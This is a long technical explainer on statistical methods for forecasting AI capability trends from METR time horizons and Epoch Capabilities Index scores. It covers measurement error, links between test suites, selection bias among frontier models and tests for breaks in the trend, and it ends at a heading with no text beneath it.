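# Forecasting AI capability trends from few model generations and a changing process

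## The forecasting problem: a short record and a changing process

Forecasting AI capability trends means using the test scores of released AI models to estimate how capable later ones will be. Here, "model" means an AI system such as GPT-4, and "statistical model" means an equation that forecasters fit to the scores. Much of the public data comes from two organisations. METR, a research non-profit, gives AI models software tasks and records which tasks they complete. Epoch AI, a research organisation, gathers results from many benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions or tasks. Both sources provide few usable data points, all from years in which developers changed how they train models and testers changed the tests.

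### What is forecast

A forecast can estimate either the best score that any model will have reached by a given date or the date when a model will first reach a given score. A forecaster with a trend line can read both estimates from it.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the first existence of a capability from its deployment in products and its measurable effect on society. Forecasts from test scores concern only first existence, and only as far as someone has tested the model and published the result.

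METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. Task length is the time a skilled human needs. A model with a 50% horizon of two hours should succeed about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the horizon describes how hard the tasks are, not how long a model can work unattended. Models are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. Horizons have grown exponentially, so forecasters plot their logarithm and describe the growth by its doubling time.

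The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) gives each model a single score, which Epoch AI estimates from 41 benchmarks. A model earns a higher score by doing well on harder benchmarks. Epoch AI combines them because scores on any one benchmark bunch near the top after one to three years, according to its *Interpreting ECI*. The drawback is that the ECI has no natural unit, unlike a time horizon, which is measured in minutes.

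Here, a model generation is a release that sets a new best score on the measure in use. The frontier series is the dated sequence of those best scores. Measurement error can decide whether a release counts as a generation. In a note for METR, one of the original time-horizon study's main authors wrote that it makes little sense to care whether a model is just below the frontier or 10% or 20% above the previous best.

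### Why the record is short

To place one model on its chart, METR launches six runs of every task, about 1,000 runs in all, which takes at least a week or two. In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gave new estimates for 14 models, 11 of which had been the best at release. At about 1,000 runs each, those 11 frontier points required more than ten thousand runs (own arithmetic). The ECI also yields far fewer frontier points than measurements. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) fitted the method behind the index to 1,324 scores from 179 models, but based its forecast only on models that were state of the art at release.

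The record has at least three sample sizes (the numbers of attempts, models and changes of training method), and a large one does not make up for a small one.

The number of attempts limits how precisely anyone knows a single model's score, and repeated attempts add less information than independent ones would, because runs of one model on one task mostly agree. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that 83% of such sets of runs were all successes or all failures, compared with about 60% expected if the runs were independent. By a standard formula, n runs with correlation ρ between them carry as much information about the average success rate as n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent runs. At an illustrative correlation of 0.5, six runs are equivalent to about 1.7 independent runs. Reruns also can't show how the model would do on other tasks, and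 the tasks themselves overlap, since the suite's 228 tasks fall into only 79 families. Even with repeated runs, METR's 95% interval for the time horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 ran from 170 to 729 minutes, around an estimate of 320.

The number of models limits how well a forecaster can estimate the slope of the trend and the scatter around it. To get a 95% prediction interval from a straight-line fit, a forecaster multiplies the estimated standard error by 3.2 with five models, 2.3 with eleven and 2.1 with twenty-five. These textbook values assume independent points with normal errors, but frontier models are not independent, because successive releases often come from the same few developers, who reuse data and methods and copy each other's advances. Scoring the same models on a second measure does not provide a second sample. When Ho and colleagues compared their capability scores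 with METR's horizons for the same models, one predicted the logarithm of the other with an R² of 0.85, so the two records reflect much of the same variation among these releases.

The small number of past changes in method limits what anyone can know about future shifts in the trend. The usual example of such a change is o1, the 2024 model that OpenAI trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. Moss (2026), in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, remarks that a line with a bend at about that time looks like a better fit to METR's full graph than a straight line. Suppose that this was the only such change in the seven years since 2019, and that changes arrive at random at a constant rate. The 95% confidence interval for that rate then runs from one change every 280 years to one every 15 months (own calculation). More test runs would not narrow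 that range, nor would more models trained in the same way.

### A process that changes

A process is stationary when the rule that produces its gains stays the same over time, and non-stationary when the rate or spread of those gains changes. A change in the measuring instrument can look to a forecaster like a change in the process, even if progress has been steady.

METR estimated that the horizon doubled every 196.5 days over the whole series since 2019, but every 88.6 days for models released since 2024. Over one year, the slower rate multiplies the horizon by 3.6 and the faster by 17. Starting from Claude Opus 4.5's 320 minutes, the horizon would reach one working month (167 hours) in about 32 months at the slower rate and in under 15 months at the faster (own calculations). The older points are misleading about next year if the change is real, but discarding them throws away much of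 a small sample if the change is a chance result of a few releases.

A change in the spread of gains is less familiar, and it affects a forecast's interval more than its central estimate. Ho and colleagues list capability scores for 17 notable models, in the units that Epoch AI later rescaled to make the ECI. After GPT-4 in March 2023, the next three listed models to set a new best score beat the previous best by 0.07, 0.10 and 0.04 units. o1-mini, a smaller sibling of o1, then gained 0.35, and the next four gains were 0.12, 0.01, 0.22 and 0.14 (own calculation). From the first three gains to the last five, the average more than doubled and the standard deviation grew about fourfold. Eight gains from a selected list are weak evidence, but a forecaster who relied on the first three would have drawn an interval far too narrow for the fourth.

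When METR enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228, its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, based on mostly overlapping sets of models. Its estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%, and its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, though neither model had changed. METR thinks it likely that the new tasks come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty. A series that joined old scores to new ones at the wrong place would show an acceleration caused partly by the change in tasks. More such changes will follow, since METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes even the enlarged suite as nearly saturated, and METR warns that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

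### Three approaches

Curve fitting is the most familiar approach. The forecaster chooses a type of curve, fits it to the frontier series and extends it. For time horizons the usual choice is log₂ H(t) = a + bt, where H is the horizon, t the date and 1/b the doubling time. Ho and colleagues fitted a straight line to their capability scores, found a rise of 0.55 units a year (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.67), and extended it to a score of about 4.4 in October 2028, compared with 2.65 for GPT-5. They call the extrapolation naive because it ignores what drives the trend. Sarma and colleagues object more generally that extrapolation assumes continuity, so it cannot predict a breakthrough or a plateau.

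Transition estimates use the changes between successive generations instead of fitting a curve. The forecaster lists how much each generation gained on the one before and how long it took to arrive, then treats the next change as another draw from that list. This requires no view about the long-run shape of progress, but it does assume that the changes are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. The eight gains above already put that assumption in doubt. If the later five come from a wider distribution than the first three, drawing from all eight gives the wrong distribution for the next gain, while drawing from only the later five leaves just five observations.

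A Bayesian hierarchical model estimates several related quantities together. Suppose that one developer has released eight models and another only two. The statistical model pulls its estimate of each developer's growth rate towards the average of all developers, and the pull is stronger for the second developer because it has less data. Statisticians call this partial pooling. Moss applied a related method to METR's data. It assumes that every AI model has an unobserved ability that follows a trend over release dates, and that every task has a difficulty that depends on how long the task takes humans, plus a random part. The forecast then includes the uncertainty about each score, which a forecaster who estimates the scores first and fits the line afterwards has to add back by other means. The drawback is that the forecaster must supply a prior for each unknown.

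A prior is a probability distribution over the unknown, set before the data come in. The likelihood is how probable the observed data would be under each possible value of the unknown. The posterior is the updated distribution, which is proportional to the prior times the likelihood. For example, a forecaster might think that horizons double every seven months or every four, and give the faster rate a prior probability of 30%. Over the next year, the best horizon rises eightfold, which is three doublings. The four-month rate implies 3 doublings in a year, and the seven-month rate implies 1.7. If outcomes scatter around the prediction with a standard deviation of one doubling, the observation is 2.3 times as likely under the faster rate. The prior odds of 30 to 70 become almost even, so the posterior probability of the faster rate is about 50%. A colleague who began at 10% ends at 20% after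 seeing the same data (own calculation). With so little data, the two still disagree, mostly because they started with different priors.

### What makes a forecast reliable

A testable forecast gives a prediction interval, a range meant to contain the future observation with a stated probability. Coverage is the share of outcomes that fall inside such intervals. If a method's 80% intervals contain about 80% of outcomes over many forecasts, readers can trust its stated uncertainty. But very wide intervals can have high coverage without being useful. An interval from one minute to a thousand years, for example, will almost certainly contain next year's best time horizon. A good method has correct coverage and keeps its intervals as narrow as that allows.

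A short record makes it hard to check coverage, the share of outcomes that fall inside a method's prediction intervals. If a method's "80%" intervals really contain 60% of outcomes, there is still about a one in six chance that eight or more of ten independent forecasts will contain the outcome (own calculation). Forecasts made from overlapping stretches of one series are not independent, so in practice ten of them provide less evidence than ten independent forecasts would.

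Trends that fit past data about equally well can give very different forecasts, as Moss's analysis shows most clearly. He fitted four trends in ability to the same METR data: a straight line, a quadratic, a power law and a curve that levels off. On a score for predicting results left out of the fit, the four differed by at most about six points, and their calibration on past task outcomes was nearly identical. But they gave different dates for a 125-year horizon, a level that some forecasters associate with AI that can automate coding. Moss's 95% interval is June 2031 to October 2033 under the straight line and July 2028 to March 2032 under the quadratic, while the curve that levels off almost never reaches 125 years. Each interval assumes that its own trend has the right shape. Much of its narrowness comes from that assumption, and the fit to past data gives no evidence of how often such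 intervals would contain the true date.

A commenter from METR objected that some of these shapes would probably fit the data going back to 2019 badly. Moss refitted all four to the longer record, and the scores then differed by at most about three points. Past data can still rule out some shapes, but the difficulty is choosing among those that remain. METR found that exponential growth fitted its horizons up to March 2025 much better than a hyperbolic curve or growth by a constant number of minutes. Moss's straight line is that same exponential, drawn on a logarithmic scale of human time.

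Testing predictions on held-out data from the same period does not show how well a method forecasts later periods. Nguyen and Fithian predicted results on task families left out of the fit more accurately than a version of METR's estimates did, which is good evidence about the accuracy of the scores. But their fit does not use release dates, so this result is not evidence about next year's scores. Even a run of successful forecasts may not carry over to other kinds of questions. Sarma and colleagues point out that a forecaster may be well calibrated on whether a benchmark score will pass 90% by a given year but badly calibrated on when AI will match human abilities in general.

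## Building the series: measure, models and measurement error

Time horizons and ECI scores are estimates that METR and Epoch AI compute by fitting statistical models to test results. Forecasts based on them therefore depend on the assumptions behind those estimates. Several of these assumptions affect the estimates for recent AI models more than those for older ones, so they can change the slope of the trend as well as its level.

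### How METR computes a time horizon

For each AI model, METR fits a curve that relates the chance of success to the length of the task:

p = σ(β(log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here t is the task's length in human time, p is the model's chance of completing it, and h and β are the two numbers to estimate. The function σ, known as the logistic function or sigmoid, turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. When t equals h, the expression inside σ is zero and p is 50%, so h is the 50% horizon. The slope β sets how fast success falls as tasks get longer. Solving for t at any other success rate gives

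t = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

The 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β), where h is the 50% horizon and β is the slope. With a slope of 1, the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon, and with a slope of 0.6 it is about a tenth. METR's figures for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 were 11 hours 59 minutes at 50% and roughly 70 minutes at 80%, which implies a slope of about 0.6 (own calculation).

METR weights each task by one over the square root of its family's size, so a family of 16 similar tasks counts as much as four unrelated ones. It uses a bootstrap to get a confidence interval for each AI model separately. It redraws families, tasks and attempts at random from the ones it has, refits the curve each time and takes the spread of the results.

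The data are thinnest for long tasks, which are the ones needed to measure the newest models. Task lengths range from one second to more than 20 hours, with none over 30 hours. The January 2026 suite had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR had measured human times for only five of them, and the other 26 lengths are estimates. Even so, increasing the number of long tasks from 14 to 31 lowered the upper limit for Claude Opus 4.5 from 4.4 to 2.3 times the central estimate.

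### How far the analysis choices move a horizon

In March 2026, METR published a note on how much its results depend on its modelling choices, prompted by an error in its code. Until 3 March, the code had included a penalty on β², a common technique called regularisation that keeps fitted slopes from becoming extreme. The penalty made every curve too shallow. As a result, 50% horizons were generally too low for weak models and too high for strong ones, which exaggerated growth, and 80% horizons were generally too low. The correction cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. If the newest point falls by 20%, the total rise shrinks by about a third of a doubling (own calculation). The January estimates quoted earlier, including 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, predate the correction.

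The logistic curve is also open to question. It predicts near-certain success on very short tasks, but AI models occasionally fail easy ones. If a model passes only 90% of tasks on which the curve predicts 99.9% success, the fitted curve becomes shallower, which raises the 50% horizon and lowers the 80% horizon. METR showed this by changing Opus 4.6's results so that it passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. Although the change only improved the model's results, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, and its 80% horizon almost doubled.

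METR then tried other curves on the same data:

- Some kept the logistic shape but gave all AI models a common slope, capped success at 99.5%, or allowed repeated attempts at one task to resemble each other.
- Others used a different formula: a Cauchy curve, which leaves more room for failures on easy tasks, or a Weibull curve, borrowed from the study of survival times.
- Two fits, one logistic and one Cauchy, minimised squared error, which reduces the influence of surprising failures.
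- The rest assumed no formula. LOESS fits short straight lines to neighbouring points, a monotone spline joins smooth pieces that only go down, an isotonic fit requires only that success never rises with length, and a rolling average takes all tasks within a factor of two in length.

For Opus 4.6, the estimates from these methods differed by a factor of about 1.5 for the 50% horizon and 2 for the 80% horizon. Most methods gave a lower 50% horizon than the published one. Estimates for other AI models generally changed less, because those models are further from the end of the task suite.

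METR compared the curves with a leave-one-family-out test. For each AI model, it removed one family of tasks, fitted the curve to the rest, predicted the results on the missing family, and repeated this for every family. The logistic curve with a common slope had the lowest error on both of METR's measures, though LOESS, Weibull and most of the other logistic versions did nearly as well. Fitting a separate slope for each AI model apparently adds more noise than useful information. Nguyen and Fithian confirmed the result, finding that the common slope beat METR's published method on eleven of their own twelve accuracy measures. For Opus 4.6, the common slope gives about 8 hours 20 minutes instead of 12 hours (worked back from METR's figures). On this evidence, the common-slope estimates are the better input for a forecast, even though METR's chart shows the estimates from its published method.

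Nguyen and Fithian also let difficulty depend on task length through a flexible curve shared by all AI models. They found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes. Moving a horizon from 3 minutes to 30 therefore takes much less improvement than moving it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. They do not dispute that horizons have grown exponentially. But a forecaster who treats every doubling as an equal step overlooks that doublings between 2 and 30 minutes take less improvement than some others.

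The choice of tasks has a larger effect than the choice of curve. About 15% of the tasks are public, so developers could in principle have trained on them. When METR dropped these tasks, most models' 50% horizons changed by 5–10%, but Opus 4.6's fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Nearly all of that drop came from RE-Bench, a set of five AI research tasks. Opus 4.6 succeeded every time on two of them where Opus 4.5 had failed or mostly failed. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR's simple checks found no sign of memorised answers. METR's explanation is that a few tasks can determine a horizon of this length. The drop in Opus 4.6's horizon is 0.74 of a doubling, or about three months of progress if horizons double every 131 days (own calculation).

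### Errors in the human times

Recorded task lengths are noisy too. METR estimates that 80% of single human timings fall within a factor of about 3 of a task's true length, and 80% of researchers' guesses fall within a factor of 4. The longest recorded lengths are therefore likely to include many overestimates, which inflates the horizons of the strongest models.

No one can remove this noise directly, so METR used a method called SIMEX, short for "simulate and extrapolate". It added extra random noise to the task lengths, refitted the horizon on 200 noisy datasets at each noise level, and measured how the horizon grew as the noise increased. If λ is the added noise as a multiple of the noise already present, the fitted relation is

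horizon with added noise / observed horizon = e^(kλ)

Setting λ to −1 gives an estimate of the horizon without noise. The results for Opus 4.6 were:

| Curve | Adjusted 50% horizon, all tasks | Change from unadjusted | Adjusted, private tasks only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic, separate slopes | 7h 38m | −36% | 5h 20m |
| Logistic, 99.5% ceiling | 7h 4m | −37% | 5h 9m |
| Logistic, common slope | 7h 51m | −6% | 5h 36m |
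| Weibull | 6h 49m | −39% | 5h 13m |

The four methods agree better after the adjustment. The common slope hardly changes, which is another reason to prefer it. But SIMEX extrapolates a trend into a region with no data. When METR added about as much noise as the data already contain, the effect on the horizon ranged from nothing to a 150% increase. METR says it can't rule out a reduction anywhere from 0% to 60%. A cruder check, capping all task lengths at eight hours, cut recent horizons by only 10–15%.

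*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), an unreviewed LessWrong post whose code was mostly written by AI, suggests that some errors make METR's time horizons too short. METR averages only the successful human attempts, which leaves out people who gave up or failed. Horizons rose by 28–47% when the reanalysis included these failures. Including the uncertainty in human times widened the confidence intervals by 14%. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would move all horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, which makes sense because an error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor cannot change their growth rate.

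The exception would be an error that varies with task length. ErnestScribbler suggests that METR may have given its harder tasks to stronger people, though he could not test this. If so, their times would make long tasks look shorter than they are for a typical professional, and METR would be underestimating growth.

### How Epoch AI builds the ECI

The ECI uses a similar curve, with whole benchmarks in place of single tasks:

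expected score = σ(α(C − D))

C is the AI model's ability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is the benchmark's slope. The fit estimates all three together from a table of models and benchmarks. The method is item response theory, which educational testers developed to compare students who sat different exams. A model is expected to score 50% on a benchmark when its ability equals the difficulty. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the example of WeirdML and ARC-AGI, which both have a difficulty of 145.4. To go from 20% to 80%, a model needs about 35 more ECI points on WeirdML, which has a slope of 0.08, and about 13 more on ARC-AGI, which has a slope of 0.21.

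The formula does not determine the scale. Adding 10 to every ability and difficulty leaves the predicted scores unchanged, and so does doubling all abilities and difficulties while halving all slopes. Ho and colleagues fixed the scale by setting the difficulty and slope of one benchmark, WinoGrande. Epoch AI now sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. A 20-point difference is therefore a gap as large as the one between those two models. Because the zero point is arbitrary, a model at 150 is not 15% more capable than one at 130.

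Comparing differences is more reasonable, but it depends on the sigmoid. Under the formula, a rise from 50% to 80% on a benchmark counts as much as a rise from 80% to 94% (own calculation). Another curve could fit the scores about as well and space the models differently. A straight ECI trend is thus partly a result of the chosen curve. The relation that Ho and colleagues found between ability and time horizons gives the differences some outside meaning. In their original units it is

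horizon in minutes = e^(3.69C − 4.58)

For GPT-5, with C = 2.65, this gives 181 minutes (own calculation), between METR's estimates of 138 and 214 minutes under its two task suites.

By December 2026 Epoch AI had changed how it fits the index. Ho and colleagues had used least squares, and their error bars showed how far a model's ability could move before the fit became 5% worse. Those bars have no stated probability of containing the true value. The current version is Bayesian and reports a 90% interval for each model. It lets the amount of noise differ between benchmarks and gives ability a wide, flat prior. It uses no information about release dates, developers or computing power. This helps forecasters, because a fit that assumed steady progress would make the series look smoother than the evidence supports.

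For the new intervals, Epoch AI rescales every draw from the posterior so that the two anchor models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, score exactly 130 and 150. This removes the anchors' own uncertainty and passes it to the other models. For example, if a revision moved GPT-5 10% closer to Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the raw scale, a new model at 165 would rise to about 169 although its own scores had not changed (own calculation). Recent models above the upper anchor share this error, so their published intervals are not independent. A forecaster needs the joint posterior draws or has to refit the index.

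A single number also hides specialisation. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models scored above the index's prediction on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and below it on GeoBench, which uses images. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* estimates four abilities instead of one. Specialisation can mislead forecasters when the mix of benchmarks changes. If Epoch AI added several coding benchmarks, a model strong in coding could gain points even though the model had not changed.

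### Joining versions and filling gaps

When a test changes, old and new scores need a common scale before they can form one series. Costa (2026) examined how well the public record supports linking scores in this way in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*. His record covers 62 selected AI systems up to 12 August 2026.

For seven systems measured under both Time Horizon 1.0 and 1.1, Costa regressed the new log₂ horizon on the old one. A slope of 1 would mean that the new suite had multiplied every horizon by the same factor, without changing growth rates. He found a slope of 1.206, with a 95% interval of 1.021 to 1.390, so one doubling on the old scale appears as about 1.2 on the new. Dividing METR's old doubling time since 2023, 165 days, by this slope gives 137 days (own calculation), close to the 131 that METR reported. Both results come from largely the same measurements,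 so their agreement isn't independent confirmation, but it does show that changing the tasks is enough to explain most of the apparent speed-up between versions.

The link is also too imprecise to convert single models well. METR's January table lists seven models with both estimates, and a regression on those gives a slope of 1.26 (own calculation). Costa's data date from after the March correction, which may explain his lower figure. The January link raises horizons above roughly one hour and lowers shorter ones. It converts GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's 173 minutes on the old suite to about 230 minutes on the new one, with a 95% prediction interval from about 110 to 480. The conversion alone adds uncertainty of about a factor of two in each direction. Applying the link to models from before GPT-4 would be unwise, because their horizons depend on very short tasks and all the tasks METR added came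 from HCAST, its collection of longer ones.

Costa calculates that a link based on seven systems has an 80% chance of detecting a stretch only if the stretch is around 25% or more. To detect a 10% stretch reliably, METR would have to run about 31 systems on both versions, but it reran 14 of 33. His regression also treats the old horizons as exact. Random error in them would normally make the slope look too small, though this is complicated by the fact that the two versions share tasks.

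The software that runs the tests also affects the scores. When METR ran the same set of old tasks on a new evaluation system, Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon rose from 122 minutes to 164, while that of OpenAI's o3 fell from 94 to 78. METR attributes only a small share of the overall change to the new system. Still, a usable series needs the test version, software and token budget recorded beside each score.

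METR published a further revision, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November 2026. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds tasks far longer than those in the original suite, and more open-ended ones. The longer tasks should help measure models with time horizons above 16 hours. But attaching the new estimates to the Time Horizon 1.1 series requires another link, estimated from models that METR ran on both suites.

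Some forecasters would like to predict capability from training compute instead of from dates, but there is little data for that. In Costa's audit, only seven of 62 systems have both a training-compute estimate and a METR horizon. Compute is missing for 19 of the 27 closed systems, whose developers keep the model weights private. It is known for all 35 open-weight systems, but none of those has a horizon in his record. That absence partly reflects his selection, since METR's log of updates includes open-weight models such as DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b. Compute data really is missing at the frontier, though, and not at random, because developers choose what to disclose.

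Costa also found that 52 of the 71 quantitative results in his record, or 73%, came from METR's Time Horizon 1.1 programme. By a standard measure of concentration, the record is as concentrated as if it came from 1.85 equally sized sources. His sample is curated, so the percentage doesn't describe AI evaluation as a whole. The 52 time horizons share one set of tasks and one method, so an error in either affects all of them.

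Missing benchmark scores are an easier problem. In *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026) collected public scores for 84 AI models on 133 benchmarks, but only 23.3% of the possible scores existed. They found that two underlying numbers per model account for most of the variation, and used this to predict scores they had hidden, with a median error of 4.6 percentage points. In a harder test, they predicted the scores of 27 newly released models using only data from before each release and five of the model's own scores. The median error was 4.8 points.

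How much such an error matters depends on the score. On ARC-AGI, an error of 4.6 points around a score of 50% corresponds to about 0.9 ECI points. Around 95%, it corresponds to between 3 and 12 ECI points, depending on its direction (own calculations). Predicted scores are therefore least useful for frontier models, which matter most to a forecast and often score near the top of older benchmarks.

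A deeper objection to filling the gaps is that the prediction assumes a new model follows the pattern of earlier ones, so it can't be evidence that the new model has broken that pattern. The ECI's formula works with an incomplete table, so it is safer to leave the gaps empty. A forecaster who uses predicted scores should give them larger errors in the fit than measured scores.

### Which AI models count

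The most common rule, which produces the frontier series, keeps only models that set a record. It suits forecasts of how good the best model will be, but it favours models whose measured scores are too high by chance. METR's January intervals imply a standard error of about 0.4 to 0.6 doublings for each horizon. Suppose two models have the same true horizon and independent standard errors of 0.5 doublings. The higher of the two estimates will on average be 22% too high, and the highest of four will be 43% too high. If half of the error variance comes from shared tasks, which shift all the models' estimates together, these figures fall to 15% and 29% (own calculations). The bias grows as developers release more models of similar strength, which can make the measured frontier rise faster than the true one.

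A forecaster can instead follow named releases, such as GPT-4 and GPT-5. This avoids selecting models by their scores, but it lets developers control the spacing between generations, since they decide which models get a new number. In the list by Ho and colleagues, GPT-4.5 scored 2.09, below the 2.16 of the earlier o1-mini. A series based on GPT numbers would count GPT-4.5 as a generation and leave out o1-mini, even though o1-mini scored about halfway between GPT-4 and GPT-5.

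The daily-best rule records the highest score so far on every calendar day. This makes it easy to look up the best score on a given date, but it adds no information. The 11 record-setting models in METR's January release span nearly a thousand days. A regression that treated those days as independent observations would make the standard error of the slope about nine times too small (own calculation). The flat stretch after the latest record also pulls the fitted slope down.

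All three rules depend on which models get tested. METR warns readers not to treat its chart as a complete record of the most capable models. It prioritizes evaluations that inform its work on the risks of AI autonomy, and in September 2026 it still had no horizons for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5. A gap between two points on the chart may therefore mean that METR skipped a model, which would make the next gain look larger than it was. *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index* says that Epoch AI also prioritizes frontier models, which leaves weaker ones with patchier data.

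Epoch AI publishes one ECI value per model, based on the model's best score on each benchmark across settings such as reasoning effort. A developer that offers more settings therefore gives its model more chances at a high score. Epoch AI includes a model only if at least four of its benchmark scores lie between 10% and 90%, so a very strong model could fail to qualify until harder benchmarks appear.

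Models that developers keep for internal use are missing from both public series. In November 2026 METR reported on a study of Anthropic's internal data. It estimated that Anthropic's progress since October 2025 had been 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8 (Infobae, *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA*, 2026). The technical document for Claude Haiku 5.5 had given 1.7, and METR said its figure was higher because it included unreleased models. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (by the blogger thezvi) argues that the public models alone would also fit a single jump followed by growth at the old rate, but that the internal models rule this out. Outsiders can't check this claim, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. A forecaster should at least decide whether the target is the best public model or the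 best model in existence, and use the same definition for the data and the outcome.

### Carrying measurement error into the forecast

It helps to separate errors by how they affect the trend. Write θ for an AI model's true log₂ horizon and y for the measured one. For model i,

y_i = θ_i + c + d(θ_i − θ̄) + e_i

where θ̄ is the average of the true values. The term c is a shift common to all models, such as human times that are all too long. The term d stretches or compresses the scale, and e_i is the error peculiar to one model. A shift changes the forecast level but leaves the doubling time alone. A stretch multiplies the slope of the trend by 1 + d. METR's regularisation error acted as a stretch, as did the change from Time Horizon 1.0 to 1.1. Errors peculiar to single models add scatter around the line, and more models help to average them out.

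More models do not average out a shared error. Take eleven models with a standard error of 0.5 doublings each. If all the errors are independent, the average level of the series has a standard error of 0.15 doublings. If half of the variance is shared, it is 0.37 (own calculation). METR's published intervals can't tell a forecaster which case applies, because METR runs the bootstrap for each model separately. Its raw data are public, however, so a forecaster can rerun the analysis in a way that keeps the shared part:

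1. Draw one random set of task families, tasks and attempts, and use the same families and tasks for every AI model.
2. Draw new human times for those tasks from their estimated error, and choose one of the curves that did well in METR's test.
3. Recompute all horizons and decide again which models set records.
4. Fit the trend and draw one forecast from it, including the scatter around the line.
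5. Repeat a few thousand times and take the range of the forecasts.

Each repetition is one possible version of the whole record. Identifying the record-setters again each time matters because a fixed list assumes that the models with lucky measurements would always set records. Identifying them again does not remove the upward bias, though. To remove it, the statistical model has to estimate true ability and measurement error together, as Moss's joint model does.

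For the ECI, a forecaster can replace the first three steps with whole draws from the posterior, so that all models in a draw share the same benchmark difficulties and scale.

The scatter of measured horizons around a fitted line already includes each model's own error, so adding the published standard errors would count that error twice and make the interval too wide for the next measurement on the same suite. That interval also does not need to include the shared shift, which will affect the next measurement as it affected the earlier ones. A forecast of the true horizon needs to include the shared shift in full, and a forecast of a score on a future suite needs to include the error of the link between suites. Judging by the seven models that METR measured twice, that link error alone is about a factor of two in each direction.

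## Checking whether the trend has changed

A forecaster has to decide how much of the series still describes the current pace of progress. A straight line through all of Epoch AI's frontier scores from December 2021 to December 2025 rises by about 11 points a year, while a line through only the scores since April 2024 rises by about 16 (own calculations).

### Searching for a break

The simplest test compares a straight line with a line that bends once:

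one line: y = a + bt

two-piece line: y = a + bt + d × max(0, t − τ)

Here y is the score, t is the date and τ is the date of the break. The slope is b before the break and b + d after it. The two lines meet at τ, so the formula allows the slope to change but does not allow the score to jump.

The two-piece line always fits at least as well, because it turns into the straight line when d is zero. A fair comparison therefore has to charge for the extra parameters. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) does this:

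BIC = k ln n − 2 ln L

where k is the number of parameters, n the number of points and L the likelihood of the data under the best fit. Lower is better. With normal errors this becomes n ln(RSS/n) + k ln n plus a constant, where RSS is the sum of squared distances from the line. The older Akaike criterion (AIC) charges 2 per parameter instead of ln n, which is 2.8 for 17 points.

Epoch AI ran this comparison on a version of the ECI refitted to 149 models. The running maximum of the scores gave 17 frontier points. Epoch AI fitted the two-piece line by least squares at each of 5,000 candidate break dates and kept the date with the smallest RSS. The best date was 8 April 2024, with slopes of 8.3 points a year before it and 15.5 after, a ratio of 1.85. The BIC fell from 50.4 for one line to 47.0 for two pieces, and the AIC fell from 48.8 to 43.6. Epoch AI converts the BIC difference into a Bayes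 factor of 5.7 in favour of a break, so a forecaster who started at even odds would now put the probability of a break at about 85%.

Searching over dates makes a bend more likely to appear by chance. Epoch AI counted the break date as a parameter, but the usual theory behind the BIC doesn't cover a parameter that has no meaning when there is no break. With 17 evenly spaced points and independent normal errors, a steady trend would produce an improvement in fit this large about 0.7% of the time at a date chosen in advance, and about 4% of the time at the best date in the search (own calculations). There is still evidence of a break after accounting for the search, but it is much weaker than it would be if the date had been chosen in advance.

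The errors in a frontier series probably aren't independent either. A forecaster can allow for both problems by simulation:

1. Fit one line, and estimate the scatter around it and the correlation between neighbouring errors.
2. Generate a few thousand artificial histories from that line, with no break in any of them.
3. Run the whole search on each history and note how far the BIC falls.
4. Count how often the fall is as large as in the real data.

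Epoch AI instead checked its result by resampling the data 2,000 times, and the two-piece line had the lower BIC in about 80% of the samples. This is good evidence that the result doesn't depend on one or two models, but it doesn't show how often a steady trend would look bent. The resampling also gave 90% intervals of 6 to 11 points a year for the earlier slope, 13 to 18 for the later one, and 1.3 to 3.1 for their ratio. The interval for the date of the change runs from March 2023 to August 2024.

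The earlier slope is less well supported than the later one. It depends heavily on four models released between December 2021 and March 2022, whose scores have intervals 18 to 33 points wide. Starting the series at GPT-4 and keeping the break in April 2024 gives slopes of 2.7 and 16.2 (own calculation). The ratio of the later slope to the earlier one rises from 1.85 to 6, but the later slope, which matters most for forecasting, barely changes.

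Other analyses found a similar change. Ho and colleagues, using scores from 2023 onwards, also put the break in April 2024, with a ratio of 1.95. Adding earlier data lowered the ratio to about 1.7 and moved the break to mid-2024. Epoch AI found a smaller acceleration, of 40%, in METR's time horizons, and dated it to October 2024.

### How soon a break becomes visible

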